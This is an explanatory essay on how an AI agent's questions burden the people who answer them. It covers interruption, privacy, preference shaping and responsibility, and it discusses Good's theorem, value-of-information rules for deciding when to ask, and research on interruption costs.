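# The costs of asking: how an AI's questions affect the people who answer them

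## What makes a question to a person more than a request for information?

An AI system that acts for a person often lacks information it needs, and the obvious way to get it is to ask. Machine-learning research has mostly treated such questions as a way to gather information, and has studied which questions are most informative and how few the system needs. But a question also takes up the person's time. It may reveal something about them to other people, and it can change what they want or leave them answerable for what happens next. The term "query behaviour" covers when, what, how and whom an AI system asks.

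An AI agent is a language model that can act through tools such as a browser, an email account and a payment card. Suppose an employee tells one to book a work trip. The request leaves out many details the agent needs. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu et al., 2026) gives a similar example: "book a flight to London" omits the budget, the preferred departure time and the person's tolerance for layovers, and a more capable model would still need someone to supply them. The agent might therefore ask the traveller, "window or aisle?" or "the refundable fare costs 90 more, take it?" It might ask the hotel, "is the room suitable for a guest recovering from surgery?" If the traveller has been slow to confirm the dates, it might ask, "do you still want to go?"

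Philosophers of language usually class asking as a kind of requesting, a view for which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites John Searle. Searle separated real questions, which request information, from exam questions, which request that the hearer show knowledge. The fare question fits neither description well, because the agent already knows both prices and needs the traveller to make a decision and authorize the spending. Even the seat question, which does request a fact, makes a demand on someone who was probably doing something else.

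That demand is the most obvious of the costs. The seat question arrives while the traveller is writing a report, so they must stop, recall the trip, answer, and find their place again. The interruption cost is the time, errors and stress this adds to writing the report, and it can easily matter more than which seat they get.

The drawback of the hotel question is that it discloses to a stranger at a reception desk that a particular guest has had an operation. It doesn't interrupt the traveller, who may never learn that the message went out.

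Asking a traveller "Do you still want to go?" can influence whether they want to. They may have had no doubts until the question suggested there was something to doubt. Or they may have had no settled view and formed one while answering, which psychologists call preference construction. In both cases, the agent treats the answer as a preference the traveller already had, when its question helped produce it.

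When an AI agent asks a traveller which fare to buy, it transfers responsibility for the choice to them. If the agent buys a cheap ticket that can't be changed without asking the traveller, and their meeting moves, the agent or the company that built it is responsible for the bad choice. If the agent first asked whether to pay more for a changeable ticket and the traveller tapped "no" between two other messages, the loss looks like the traveller's fault, even though they saw only one line of text and the agent had read the fare rules.

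Questions exhaust a person's attention only when there are many of them. Questions about seats, meals, luggage and loyalty numbers might each be reasonable alone, but a traveller who has just answered all four may have little attention left for the fare and may approve it unread. The questions need not concern the same trip. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that share one human, where an agent that searches for a missing detail itself leaves that person free to help with the other tasks.

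*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual case for clarifying questions as resting on informational value: the assistant learns the missing context and so gives a better answer. The paper points out that the exchange may also affect the user. When two people talk, a question, an answer and an acknowledgment help to establish that they understand each other well enough to go on, which linguists and psychologists call grounding. A traveller who has answered "aisle" to a question about seats may come away feeling that the agent understands the whole trip, and so check the hotel dates less closely. The question could instead draw attention to the flight and prompt a closer check of it, and one cannot tell which will happen by reasoning alone.

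### Kinds of question

The balance of costs depends on what sort of question the agent asks. A clarifying question, such as "window or aisle?", is meant to settle what the person wants before the AI acts. Developers can give an agent a tool for asking such questions. The agents in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) had one called ask_user and were told to use it when the task was ambiguous or needed specific details. The tool accepts a question and optional context, but it has no field for what the person is doing or how many questions they have already been asked.

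The fare question is a permission prompt, a request to approve or refuse one specific action. Most of the information goes from the agent to the person, who learns what is about to happen and can stop it. A permission prompt is useful because the person might refuse, so it loses most of its value once they approve without reading.

Preference elicitation means asking a person questions to learn what they prefer, and the answers may be used well beyond the task at hand. The same question can also be asked more narrowly, to clarify the current task. Suppose an agent asks a traveller, "window or aisle?" A careless answer spoils one flight if the agent is only booking Tuesday's trip, but if the agent is filling in a profile, that answer will govern every later booking, and the traveller may have forgotten giving it.

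After the trip, the agent might ask the person to rate the hotel from one to five stars. This is a request for a label or rating, and the answer becomes data from which a system learns. The person who answers may benefit, as people do when their spam flags improve their own mail filter, but much of the benefit can go to the developer and other users. "Shall I book a taxi as well?" is an offer of further help, and the agent could finish its original task without an answer. Such an offer may be welcome, but it takes attention, and an agent can always generate another.

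Two of the four questions don't fit this scheme neatly. The message to the hotel is an ordinary enquiry to a third party, relevant here because the person it burdens most is neither asking nor answering. "Do you still want to go?" reopens a matter that the traveller's instruction had apparently settled, although it looks like a clarifying question.

### Good's theorem

A well-known argument suggests that an agent can never lose by asking. In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if each is correct relative to its own evidence. The statistician I. J. Good replied with the argument in a 1967 note. Torsell (2024) reconstructs Good's proof in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* and finds the same idea in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina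 Hosiasson, and Leonard Savage's work of 1954.

Good's theorem concerns expected utility, the average value of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If an agent can make a free observation before it chooses, and will use the result rationally, then observing first has at least as much expected utility as choosing at once. It has more if the result might change the choice for the better.

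The proof is short. Write e for a possible answer, P(e) for its probability, and EU(a | e) for the expected utility of act a given that answer. Then

Σₑ P(e) · maxₐ EU(a | e) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ P(e) · EU(a | e)

On the left side, the agent hears the answer and then chooses the best act given that answer. On the right, it must choose one act for every answer it might have heard. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare the left side to a government that gives each American state the tax regime that yields most there, so the total cannot be lower than under any single regime for the whole country. In the travel case, suppose the agent thinks it 60% likely that the traveller prefers the aisle, and counts the preferred seat as 1 and the other as 0. Booking the aisle now has an expected utility of 0.6, and booking after a truthful answer has an expected utility of 1. If only aisle seats remain, the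 answer cannot change the booking, so under the theorem the question neither helps nor harms.

Ahmed and Salow stress that "free" excludes every cost of money, time and opportunity. An agent that asks about a seat gives up almost nothing itself, but it takes up the traveller's time. If the designer leaves that time out of the agent's utility function, every question counts as free, and Good's reasoning then favours asking about anything that has any chance of improving the booking. Such an agent would be rational given its utility function, but unbearable to use. The obvious fix is to subtract the cost of asking from the expected gain, which requires someone to put a figure on that cost.

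The other condition, which Skyrms states in *The Value of Knowledge*, is that gathering the evidence must not affect the state of the world in any relevant way, and that the acts available afterwards must be equivalent to those available before. His counterexample comes from an Abbott and Costello film. Costello has to keep a match dry, and Abbott keeps asking whether it is. When they need it, Costello is sure that it is dry because he lit it a little while ago to check. Asking "Do you still want to go?" can likewise destroy the traveller's willingness, if it was the sort that lasts only while nobody examines it. The hotel question breaks the second half of the condition. Before the agent sent it, the traveller could have stayed at that hotel without anyone there knowing about the operation, and afterwards they can't, whatever the hotel replies.

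A person may also react to being asked. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists act-state independence among the theorem's requirements, which means that the agent's actions do not change the probabilities of the states of the world. This requirement can fail in strategic settings, where other parties respond to what the agent does, and more information can then lower expected utility. For example, a hotel that learns of a guest's surgery might worry about liability and say it has no suitable rooms.

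Knowing something can change what an option is worth. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz adapts an example from earlier work in which a reader prefers a crime novel to a biography but can first find out who the villain is. Finding out would spoil the novel, so the reader rationally declines the free information. Similarly, a traveller who handed over a booking to avoid thinking about it values an aisle seat less if they have to answer six questions to get it than if they have to answer none.

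Good's proof is valid, but these cases show that its premises describe reading a thermometer much better than asking a colleague. Another premise is that the agent will use the answer well. A designer cannot take this for granted, and an agent that misreads the reply has wasted the traveller's time.

### The tireless answerer

Active learning, a branch of machine learning, idealises the person who answers. Settles's *Active Learning Literature Survey* explains that an algorithm can learn from fewer labels "if it is allowed to choose the data from which it learns". *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (Gruber, Alber and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-step loop. The system trains a model on labelled examples; it selects new examples from an unlabelled pool, often those about which the model is least certain; and it sends these to an "oracle", typically a human annotator,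 for labelling. The loop repeats until the budget runs out or the model is accurate enough. The field grew out of concern about human effort, since labelling one minute of speech word by word can take ten minutes, but it usually measured that effort by counting labels. *Proactive learning* (Donmez and Carbonell, 2008) identifies four assumptions behind this approach: the oracle is never wrong, always answers, is the only one available, and charges either nothing or the same price every time. The paper proposes dropping all four and choosing the question and the answerer together, within a budget.

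Settles too observed that annotators get distracted and tired, so the field has long known about the problem, but the idealised oracle has persisted. Totakura, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*, still describe infallibility as the conventional assumption, and note that research on fallible oracles typically simulates them with machine-learning models. In the ask_user setup of *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, a simulated user returned exactly the missing details whenever the agent asked. That is a sensible way to isolate the value of the information, but the simulated user is never busy. Gruber and colleagues identify another assumption that matters for preferences, which is that each item has a single true label. A photograph of a cat usually has one, but a traveller who has never thought about seats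 may not have a true answer to give.

### The cost of not asking

Dong and colleagues consider two risks together: an agent can act on incomplete information and get the person's intention wrong, or it can interrupt too often and wear the person out. Under-asking means acting when a question was needed, and over-asking means asking when the answer wasn't needed. People may notice over-asking sooner because they see each needless question immediately, whereas a bad guess about a trip, for example, can stay hidden until the day of travel.

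Wrong guesses also waste time. If the agent buys the cheaper fare without asking and the meeting moves, the traveller may lose the ticket and spend an evening on the phone to the airline, a far longer interruption than a one-line question about the fare. They also lose control, because the agent made a decision about their trip without them. Not asking can also affect preferences. A traveller who finds an aisle seat already booked may keep it, and the agent may take this as proof that it guessed right.

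Withholding private information sometimes only postpones its disclosure. Suppose an agent doesn't tell a hotel about a traveller's surgery, and the room turns out to be up two flights of stairs. The traveller then has to explain the operation at the front desk, late at night, with other guests waiting behind them.

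## When is a question worth its cost?

An agent arranging a business trip could book an airport taxi, ask the traveller whether they want one, or do neither. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, derives a rule for choosing between these three responses. Horvitz developed the rule for LookOut, a program that read a person's email as they opened it and offered to put meetings in their calendar. A text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages estimated how likely the person was to want an appointment. LookOut drafted the appointment when that probability was high, asked the person when it was middling, and did nothing when it was low.

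### Acting, asking and doing nothing

Write p for the probability that the person wants the action. Acting has one utility if they want it and another if they don't, so its expected utility is

EU(act) = p · u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) · u(act, unwanted)

The formulas for asking and doing nothing have the same form. Plotted against p from 0 to 1, each formula is a straight line, and the best response at any p is the one with the highest line.

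Suppose that booking the taxi is worth 10 if the traveller wants it and −10 if not. Asking is worth 8 or −2, and doing nothing is worth 0 either way. Then

EU(act) = 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

EU(ask) = 8p − 2(1 − p) = 10p − 2

EU(nothing) = 0

Asking is better than doing nothing when p is above 0.2, the point where 10p − 2 = 0. Acting is better than asking when p is above 0.8, the point where 20p − 10 = 10p − 2. The agent should therefore ask when p is between 0.2 and 0.8. An agent that couldn't ask would book the taxi whenever p exceeded 0.5. Asking helps most at p = 0.5, where it is worth 3 and both acting and doing nothing are worth 0.

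The thresholds depend on the person's circumstances. Horvitz noted that an unwanted action does more harm when someone is deep in another task, and less when they have a large screen with room for a stray window. Leaving a wanted action undone does more harm when they are in a hurry. The harm of asking varies too. If a busy traveller loses a further k whenever the agent asks, the range in which asking is best shrinks to between (2 + k)/10 and (8 − k)/10. At k = 1 it runs from 0.3 to 0.7. At k = 3 both ends meet at 0.5, so the agent should never ask a traveller that busy about a taxi, however unsure it is.

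LookOut's users could enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly. Users who set the thresholds were still judging how much of a burden it was to be asked, whether or not they thought of it that way.

### What an answer is worth

Horvitz's rule takes the utilities of asking as given, 8 and −2 in the taxi case. One explanation for these numbers is that the question costs the traveller 2 and they always answer truthfully. If they want the taxi, the agent books it, for 10 − 2 = 8. If they don't, the agent does nothing, for 0 − 2 = −2. Most questions are more complicated, so the agent needs a way to calculate what an answer would be worth. The standard method comes from Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's 1961 book *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* and Ronald Howard's 1966 paper *Information Value Theory*. It calculates the value of information, which is how much an answer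 would raise the expected utility of the agent's decision, before subtracting the cost of asking.

The calculation begins with the agent's beliefs b, which give a probability b(θ) to each thing θ that the person might want. If U(θ, a) is the utility of action a when the person wants θ, then acting now is worth

V(b) = maxₐ Σ_θ b(θ) · U(θ, a)

Write b_y for what the agent would believe after hearing answer y to a question q. The best action would then be worth V(b_y). By Good's theorem, the average of V(b_y) over the possible answers can't be lower than V(b), and the value of information is the gap between them:

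VoI(q) = Σ_y P(y | q) · V(b_y) − V(b)

If c is the cost of the question, the agent should ask when VoI(q) is greater than c.

Suppose an agent must choose between a cheap fare and a flexible one for a traveller. It is 70% sure the traveller wants the cheap fare, and the right choice is worth 10 and the wrong one 0. If it buys the cheap fare without asking, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 = 7. A perfectly reliable answer would let it choose correctly every time and raise the expected value to 10, so the answer is worth 10 − 7 = 3.

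Suppose the traveller answers while doing something else, and gives the right answer only 80% of the time. The agent will hear "cheap" if the traveller wants the cheap fare and says so (0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56) or wants the flexible one and misspeaks (0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06), for a total probability of 0.62. When it hears "cheap", the cheap fare is right about 90% of the time (0.56 / 0.62). It will hear "flexible" with probability 0.24 + 0.14 = 0.38, and the flexible fare is then right about 63% of the time (0.24 / 0.38). If the agent follows the answer either way, it chooses correctly with probability 0.56 + 0.24 = 0.80. That is worth 8, only 1 more than not asking.

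| How often the answer is right | Chance of hearing "cheap" | Chance it is then right | Chance of hearing "flexible" | Chance it is then right | Expected result | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 100% | 30% | 100% | 10 | 3 |
| 80% | 62% | 90% | 38% | 63% | 8 | 1 |
| 70% | 58% | 84% | 42% | 50% | 7 | 0 |

If the traveller's answers are right 70% of the time, asking is worth nothing. When the traveller says "flexible", the odds are even, and the agent may as well buy the cheap ticket it would have bought anyway. At 60%, it should buy the cheap ticket even when the traveller asks for the flexible one. In this example, an answer has value only if the traveller is right more often than the agent's own guess, which was already right 70% of the time. If the question also costs 2, it is worth asking a traveller who will think about it, but not one who is right 80%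 of the time. Careless answers can make a question worthless even though the agent is as unsure as before and the fare matters as much.

People seem to weigh questions in a roughly similar way. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) modelled the decision to ask using expected regret, the amount a person can expect to lose by acting now instead of with full information. For the fare this is 0.3 × 10 = 3, the same as the value of a perfect answer. In the paper's first experiment, 125 people took roles such as a bartender responding to a customer who asks what drinks there are. They could list everything, list only one kind of drink, or ask what the customer wanted. Uncertainty about the customer's taste made them more likely to ask when the list was long, and more likely to list everything when it was short.

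A second experiment, with about 120 people, used instructions such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. With two cabinets instead of one, people rated themselves about 20 points out of 100 more likely to ask. A third cabinet didn't raise the rating further, although it increases the chance of opening the wrong one from a half to two thirds. People were also more inclined to ask when a mistake would be more serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, but this effect was much smaller. So people responded to both stakes and uncertainty, but less precisely than if they had followed the formula.

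### A language model does the sums

Dong and colleagues turned the calculation into a procedure that a language model can run during a conversation, without extra training. The designer supplies a list of things the person might want, and the model assigns a probability to each. The model also drafts a few yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions (five at a time in the guessing games), which keeps the number of possible replies small. For each question, it predicts how the person would reply if they wanted each thing on the list. Weighting those predictions by the probabilities it assigned gives the chance of each reply.

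Dong and colleagues then add the question and the imagined reply to the conversation and prompt the model for new probabilities, rather than updating the old ones with Bayes' rule as a statistician would. The agent compares the best action's expected utility before and after the reply, subtracts a fixed cost c from the difference, and asks the question with the highest positive result. If no question has a positive result, it acts.

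The researchers tested this on four tasks with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two models from 2025. In a game of twenty questions, the agent had to identify one of 100 animals for a reward of 1. In a medical version, it started from a real chat between a doctor and a patient and had to choose among 15 diagnoses for a reward of 10. In the flight task, it saw which flights a traveller had picked in five earlier rounds and had to predict their choice from three new ones. For the shopping task, the researchers deleted some details from instructions such as one for a red Adidas t-shirt in medium. Another language model then scored how well the agent's purchase matched the intended product.

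The other methods included never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, and instructing the model to ask as needed. The closest alternative was a confidence threshold, where the agent keeps asking until its confidence in its best guess passes a set level, such as 90%. Dong and colleagues tried several levels and compared their method with the one that did best for each task and cost. Their method needed no such tuning, though someone still had to choose c.

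The paper reports that the value-of-information agent matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The benefit was clearest in the flight task, where the agent using GPT-4.1 earned a reward of 0.36 after an average of 1.5 questions. A fixed schedule needed four questions to earn the same reward, and an agent that never asked earned 0.17.

The count seems to treat narrow losses as matches. Dong and colleagues combined the animal and medical games into one score, whose figures work out to ten animal games plus one diagnosis, for a maximum of 20. At a cost of 0.01 per question, GPT-4.1 scored 14.14 with the value-of-information method and 14.40 with a fixed schedule of up to twenty questions, a difference that hardly matters. The method's clear losses came when questions were expensive. In runs of the same games with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it led the best rival by 0.34 to 1.36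 points when a question cost 0.05 or less. At a cost of 0.10, it scored 1.38, compared with 2.28 for a confidence threshold of 50%. At 0.20, it scored −0.96, below the 0 the agent would have scored by asking nothing.

One likely reason is that the model overestimated the value of the answers. The method estimates a question's value from the model's probabilities, which Dong and colleagues found reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diagnoses. An agent that overrates answers will ask too many questions, and each needless question does more harm as the cost per question rises. This is a serious weakness in a method meant to spare people's attention, because it most needs to be right about high-cost questions. The experiments also had no human users, and the researchers chose the costs themselves. In a later test with a value-of-information gate, users' burden did not fall.

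### Why stakes matter

A confidence threshold treats two equally uncertain decisions alike, even if one matters more. Suppose the agent is 70% sure about both the traveller's seat and their fare. If the right seat is worth 1 and the right fare is worth 100, a perfect answer is worth 0.3 for the seat and 30 for the fare. If each question has a cost of 2, the agent should ask about the fare and guess the seat. With a threshold of 90%, it would ask about both, and with a threshold of 60%, it would ask about neither.

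The more harm a wrong action would do, the surer the agent should be before acting. In the taxi example, it should stop asking and act once p reaches 0.8. If the action were instead a non-refundable booking, with a utility of −100 if the traveller didn't want it, then EU(act) = 110p − 100, and the agent should act only once p reaches 0.98.

Dong and colleagues illustrate the difference with two conversations, both at a cost of 0.05 per question. In the medical one, the method with a 90% confidence threshold stopped after nine questions with a wrong diagnosis of irritable bowel syndrome. The value-of-information agent estimated the value of another question at 0.70, continued to thirteen questions, and changed the diagnosis to constipation. In the animal game, the agent chose "alpaca" after eight questions, when the model's confidence was only 55%, because another question was no longer worth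 its cost. The threshold method asked seventeen questions and gave the same answer. The researchers picked these two cases to make the point, but the agent behaved as the formula predicts.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a larger comparison. It tested a value-of-information agent against agents that tried to become more certain of what the person meant, whether or not that would improve the result. The agents had to answer ambiguous factual questions, such as who played Santa in a film with several remakes. With GPT-5.4-mini, the certainty-seeking agents asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions and gave answers of similar quality. They could ask about a distinction that made no difference to the answer, as a travel agent would by asking "window or aisle?" when only aisle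 seats are left.

### What a better cost term can repair

Dong and colleagues' experiments give every question the same cost, whether it is the first or the tenth, and whether the person is in a meeting or having coffee. They fixed the cost for simplicity, but their rule for when to ask works with any other cost. A designer could replace c with a cost that depends on what the person is doing and how many questions they have already answered. Horvitz's utilities could already change with the user's attention. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues base the cost on message length. It is zero up to a word budget, then grows, reaching 1 at twice the budget. Their formula applies to each message separately, so ten short questions in a row would have no cost, though many people would find them more tiresome than one long question.

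A more detailed cost still has to be in the same units as the benefit, and there is no natural way to convert between a better fare and a minute of broken concentration. Tsvilodub and colleagues faced this problem when they considered extending their model to physical actions. An answer that is too long wastes time, while breaking down the wrong door may be irreversible, and they saw no obvious way to measure both on the same scale. Somebody has to choose a conversion rate, and that choice may affect how often the agent asks more than anything else in the formula.

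Looking only one question ahead causes a different kind of error. Suppose the flexible fare is right only if the meeting might move and the employer won't pay for changes, and each of these has a 50% chance of being true. The cheap fare is then right three times in four, so buying it immediately is worth 7.5. If the agent asks only about the meeting, half the time it learns that the cheap fare is right, which is worth 10, and half the time it faces an even choice, which is worth 5. The average is still 7.5, so the question seems worthless, as does asking only about the employer. But with both answers the agent would always choose correctly, which is worth 10. If each question costs 1, asking both leaves 8, which is better than buying immediately, but an agent that looks only one question ahead will ask neither.

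Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that their agent is short-sighted in this way. They adopted the shortcut because full planning over conversations is computationally intractable. Changing the cost term can't fix the fare example, because the agent there misjudges the benefit. It can help with the opposite mistake, where the agent uses up the traveller's attention on seats and leaves none for the fare. The designer can assign early questions a higher cost to account for the attention that later ones will need.

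The agent should also consider what happens if it acts and is wrong. Suppose the airline exchanges tickets for free for a day, and that answering a question and correcting a mistake each reduce the value to the traveller by 2. Asking first is worth 10 − 2 = 8. Buying the cheap fare and waiting for a complaint is worth 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 9.4, because only three travellers in ten will need to complain. If the ticket can't be exchanged, buying at once is worth 7, so asking is better.

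Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built this comparison into their agent. With a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and the largest word budget, the agent asked 5.6 questions per conversation when its first answer was final and 2.6 when users could correct it. In the second case, it also received 1.3 corrections per conversation. But the simulated users judged every answer, whereas a real traveller may not look at the ticket until the meeting moves, by which time the free exchange period has ended.

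The formula can allow for unreliable answers, as the fare calculation did, but only if the agent knows how unreliable they are. Suppose the agent takes every answer as true and the traveller is right 60% of the time. Following the answers is then worth 6, while buying the cheap fare without asking is worth 7, so asking does harm even before counting the traveller's time. If the traveller is right 80% of the time, asking appears to be worth 3 but is really worth 1. Subtracting 2 from the apparent value would make the agent as reluctant to ask as it should be. But the agent must also decide how far to believe the answer it gets, and for that it needs a better model of the person.

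Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested their agent with a simulated user who, in a fifth of the exchanges, didn't pay attention and gave a reply such as "I don't remember exactly" or "Just go with your best guess". The agent had no warning, yet its answers remained the best or very close to it, and it also coped when such replies became more common. This is encouraging, but such replies are plainly not answers, so an agent can simply keep the beliefs it had. A distracted "no" to the flexible fare would be harder to handle because it looks the same as a considered one.

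The formula, like Good's theorem, assumes that asking about a preference doesn't change it, and no cost term can fix that assumption. Suppose a traveller would have been content with the cheap fare until the agent asked, "are you sure you don't want flexibility?" The traveller now wants the flexible fare, the agent buys it, and the formula gives the result a full 10. To penalize the agent for this, a designer would have to specify how much worse off the traveller is, which depends on whether the earlier or the later preference counts.

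## What does an interruption cost, and when does it cost least?

In the taxi example, a single number, k, stood for the extra loss a busy traveller suffers when the agent asks a question. Experiments on interruption have measured the lost time, errors and stress that k combines, and these don't always increase together.

Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, had 48 people, most of them German university students, play a human resources manager who returns from holiday to a full inbox. Each person answered three batches of twelve emails, one of them without interruption. During the other two, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged about every two minutes with a question they had to deal with at once. The questions in one of these batches were about staffing, like the emails, and those in the other were about something unrelated, such as how many hot dogs to buy for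 240 people.

The researchers timed only the email work, not the time spent on the supervisor's questions. Participants took 22.8 minutes without interruptions and about 20.5 with them. They made no more errors and were just as polite, though their emails were slightly shorter. But their stress ratings rose from 6.9 to above 9 on a 20-point scale, and frustration rose from 4.7 to about 6.5. Questions on the same topic as the emails had the same effect on speed as questions about hot dogs. Mark and colleagues suggest that people who expect interruptions work faster to make up for the time they will lose, and that working faster strains them. An employer who looked only at output would miss this strain. It appeared after about 20 minutes, and the experiment was too short to show whether people would get used to it over a working day.

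### During a task or between tasks

*On the need for attention-aware systems* (Bailey and Konstan, 2006) describes an experiment that varied when extra work arrived but not how much of it there was. Fifty people did computer tasks of about 30 seconds each, such as adding four numbers or answering questions about a passage. They also got extra tasks of about 20 seconds, such as choosing a headline for a news summary. The extra task covered the screen about halfway through a main task for half the participants, and appeared between two main tasks for the other half. *The Effects of Interruptions on Task Performance, Annoyance, and Anxiety* (Bailey, Konstan and Carlis, 2001), which first reported the experiment, was written with software in mind that interrupts people as soon as it needs their input, as many AI agents do today.

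The group interrupted during a main task took 3% to 27% longer to finish it, or one to eight seconds more, not counting the time spent on the extra task. The slowdown was small for filling in a form and large for mental addition. The group that got the extra tasks between main tasks showed no slowdown. The group interrupted mid-task also found it 64% more annoying when the extra tasks appeared, and their anxiety rose by about 12 points on a scale from 20 to 80, compared with 6 for the other group.

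They also made twice as many errors, about two in every ten main tasks instead of one. They made as many errors on the tasks that weren't interrupted as on those that were. Bailey and Konstan suggest that people held some attention in reserve for the next interruption. If so, an agent that might ask a question at any moment can cause errors even while it is silent.

Participants also finished the extra tasks about 15% faster when these came mid-task, perhaps because they wanted to get back to work, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment can't show whether rushing made their answers worse, because the extra tasks had no right answers. If people also rush their answers to an agent's questions, those answers may become less reliable. In the fare example, a drop in reliability from 100% to 80% reduced an answer's value by two thirds.

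### A few seconds

Many permission prompts take only a moment to answer. Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014), in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, tested interruptions of that length on 300 students. The students repeatedly worked through seven steps in a fixed order, one for each letter of UNRAVEL. Each step was a small decision about the characters they saw. At U they judged whether a character was underlined or in italics, and at N whether a letter was near to or far from the start of the alphabet. Nothing on the screen showed which step came next. About every six steps, the students were interrupted and had to type either two or four characters before they could continue.

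When students were interrupted to type four characters, which took 4.4 seconds on average, they resumed at the wrong step 5.8% of the time, compared with an error rate of 1.8% at other points. Typing two characters took 2.8 seconds, and the error rate was 4.3% instead of 2.0%, or roughly one extra mistake for every 43 interruptions. When students resumed at the right step, they carried it out as accurately as at other times, and the extra mistakes were gone by the second step after the interruption. Students didn't slow down after the shorter interruptions, so they couldn't have told from their pace that they had lost their place.

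This may explain why interruptions caused no extra errors in the email experiment. Someone clearing an inbox can see which messages are left, whereas the UNRAVEL students had to remember their place. Altmann and colleagues designed their task to produce plenty of mistakes, so its exact error rates won't apply to ordinary work. But a three-second prompt is probably riskier for a nurse partway through a medication round than for someone answering emails.

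### Where the 23 minutes came from

The best-known figure about interruptions, that people need 23 minutes to refocus after one, does not appear in Mark's 2008 paper, which Okonkwo credits for it in *Email and attention*. The nearest number in the paper is 22.8 minutes, the time participants took to answer twelve emails without interruptions.

The figure comes from an interview about office work that Gloria Mark gave to Gallup in 2006. People returned to 81.9% of interrupted work on the same day, and for that work the average time until they resumed was 23 minutes and 15 seconds. That time includes the interruption itself and anything else they did before going back, but not the time they took to concentrate once they had returned. Retellings have lost this distinction, including a notice on the website of UC Irvine, Mark's own university, which says she discovered that it takes over 23 minutes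 "to fully regain focus".

In *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, Iqbal and Horvitz (2007) logged people's use of applications and windows at work, along with incoming email and instant-message alerts. When people left a task because of an alert, they spent nearly ten minutes on average on whatever it had led them to, then another 10 to 15 minutes on other things before they returned to focused work on the original task.

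The laboratory experiments couldn't have found this, because their participants had to go straight back to work. A traveller who opens a travel app to answer "window or aisle?" may then read three other messages. The question causes some of that delay, but some of it may be a break the traveller was about to take anyway. If a designer assumed that every question takes 23 minutes, the agent would almost never ask, but if the designer counted only the few seconds that Bailey and Konstan measured, it would ask too readily, because that figure leaves out the stress and the time spent on other things.

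### Four ways to time a question

Daniel McFarlane, a computer scientist, distinguished four ways for a system to interrupt someone. An immediate interruption appears as soon as the system has a question. In a negotiated interruption, the system signals that it has a question, and the person decides when to look. The signal might be a badge on an icon. A mediated interruption goes through an intermediary, such as another program or a human assistant, which decides when to pass it on. Scheduled interruptions come at set times, as when an agent presents all its questions at four o'clock.

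McFarlane compared the four in a 2002 experiment in which people played a video game while a second task kept interrupting them. Negotiation gave the best performance overall. Immediate interruption was better only when the second task had to start quickly. This exception matters for an agent because a traveller who can ignore the badge may do so until the cheap fare has gone. Negotiation also takes some attention, because the traveller has to notice the badge and decide whether to open it.

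Mediation spares the person that decision, but the intermediary has to know when they are free. Horvitz and Johnson Apacible, in *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption* (2003), estimated this from computer activity, sound, video and calendars. Their models gave a probability to each state of attention s the person might be in, given the evidence E, and weighted the cost of interrupting in that state by its probability:

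expected cost = Σₛ P(s | E) · cost(s)

If interrupting the traveller costs 6 when they are concentrating and 1 when they aren't, and the system estimates a 70% chance that they are concentrating, the expected cost is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 1 = 4.5. An agent can replace the fixed c in the value-of-information rule with this expected cost. The same question may then be worth asking at noon but not at ten, if the traveller is less likely to be concentrating at noon.

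James Fogarty and colleagues found in *Predicting Human Interruptibility with Sensors* (2005) that models using simple office sensors could estimate how interruptible people were about as well as human observers could. Human observers often get this wrong, so matching them is a modest standard, and the workers in the study came from a narrow group. The models predicted how interruptible people reported being, which may differ from how much an interruption would harm their work. A system that listens for conversation to time its interruptions also collects a lot of other information about the office.

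Waiting for the person to finish what they are doing needs less surveillance. In Bailey and Konstan's experiment, a delay of a few seconds was enough, but their tasks lasted only half a minute, and someone writing a report may not reach a natural break for an hour. Even at a break, people found an extra task more annoying when the main task before it had been harder, and one participant said they wanted a rest first. Adamczyk and Bailey, in *If Not Now, When?*, modelled how people divide a task into parts to find better and worse moments to interrupt it. The timing affected people's mood and how they judged the system that interrupted them.

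### When the work needs the answer

While an agent waits for a good moment to ask, it may be building on a wrong guess. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* measured how quickly an answer loses value as an agent's work goes on. The researchers ran agents on 84 task descriptions with a detail removed and didn't let them ask questions. A message supplied the missing detail after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the same model had needed with full instructions.

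The table covers two of the three sets of tasks and gives the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded. MCP-Atlas has short tasks that take 6 to 20 actions with software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro has repairs to real programs, some of which take over 100 actions. A missing goal means the agent hasn't been told what to produce, and a missing input means it hasn't been told which data to use.

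| Tasks and missing detail | Full instructions | Supplied at 10% | Supplied at 50% | Supplied at 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 80% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 40% |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 57% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 33% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 83% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 83% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 63% |

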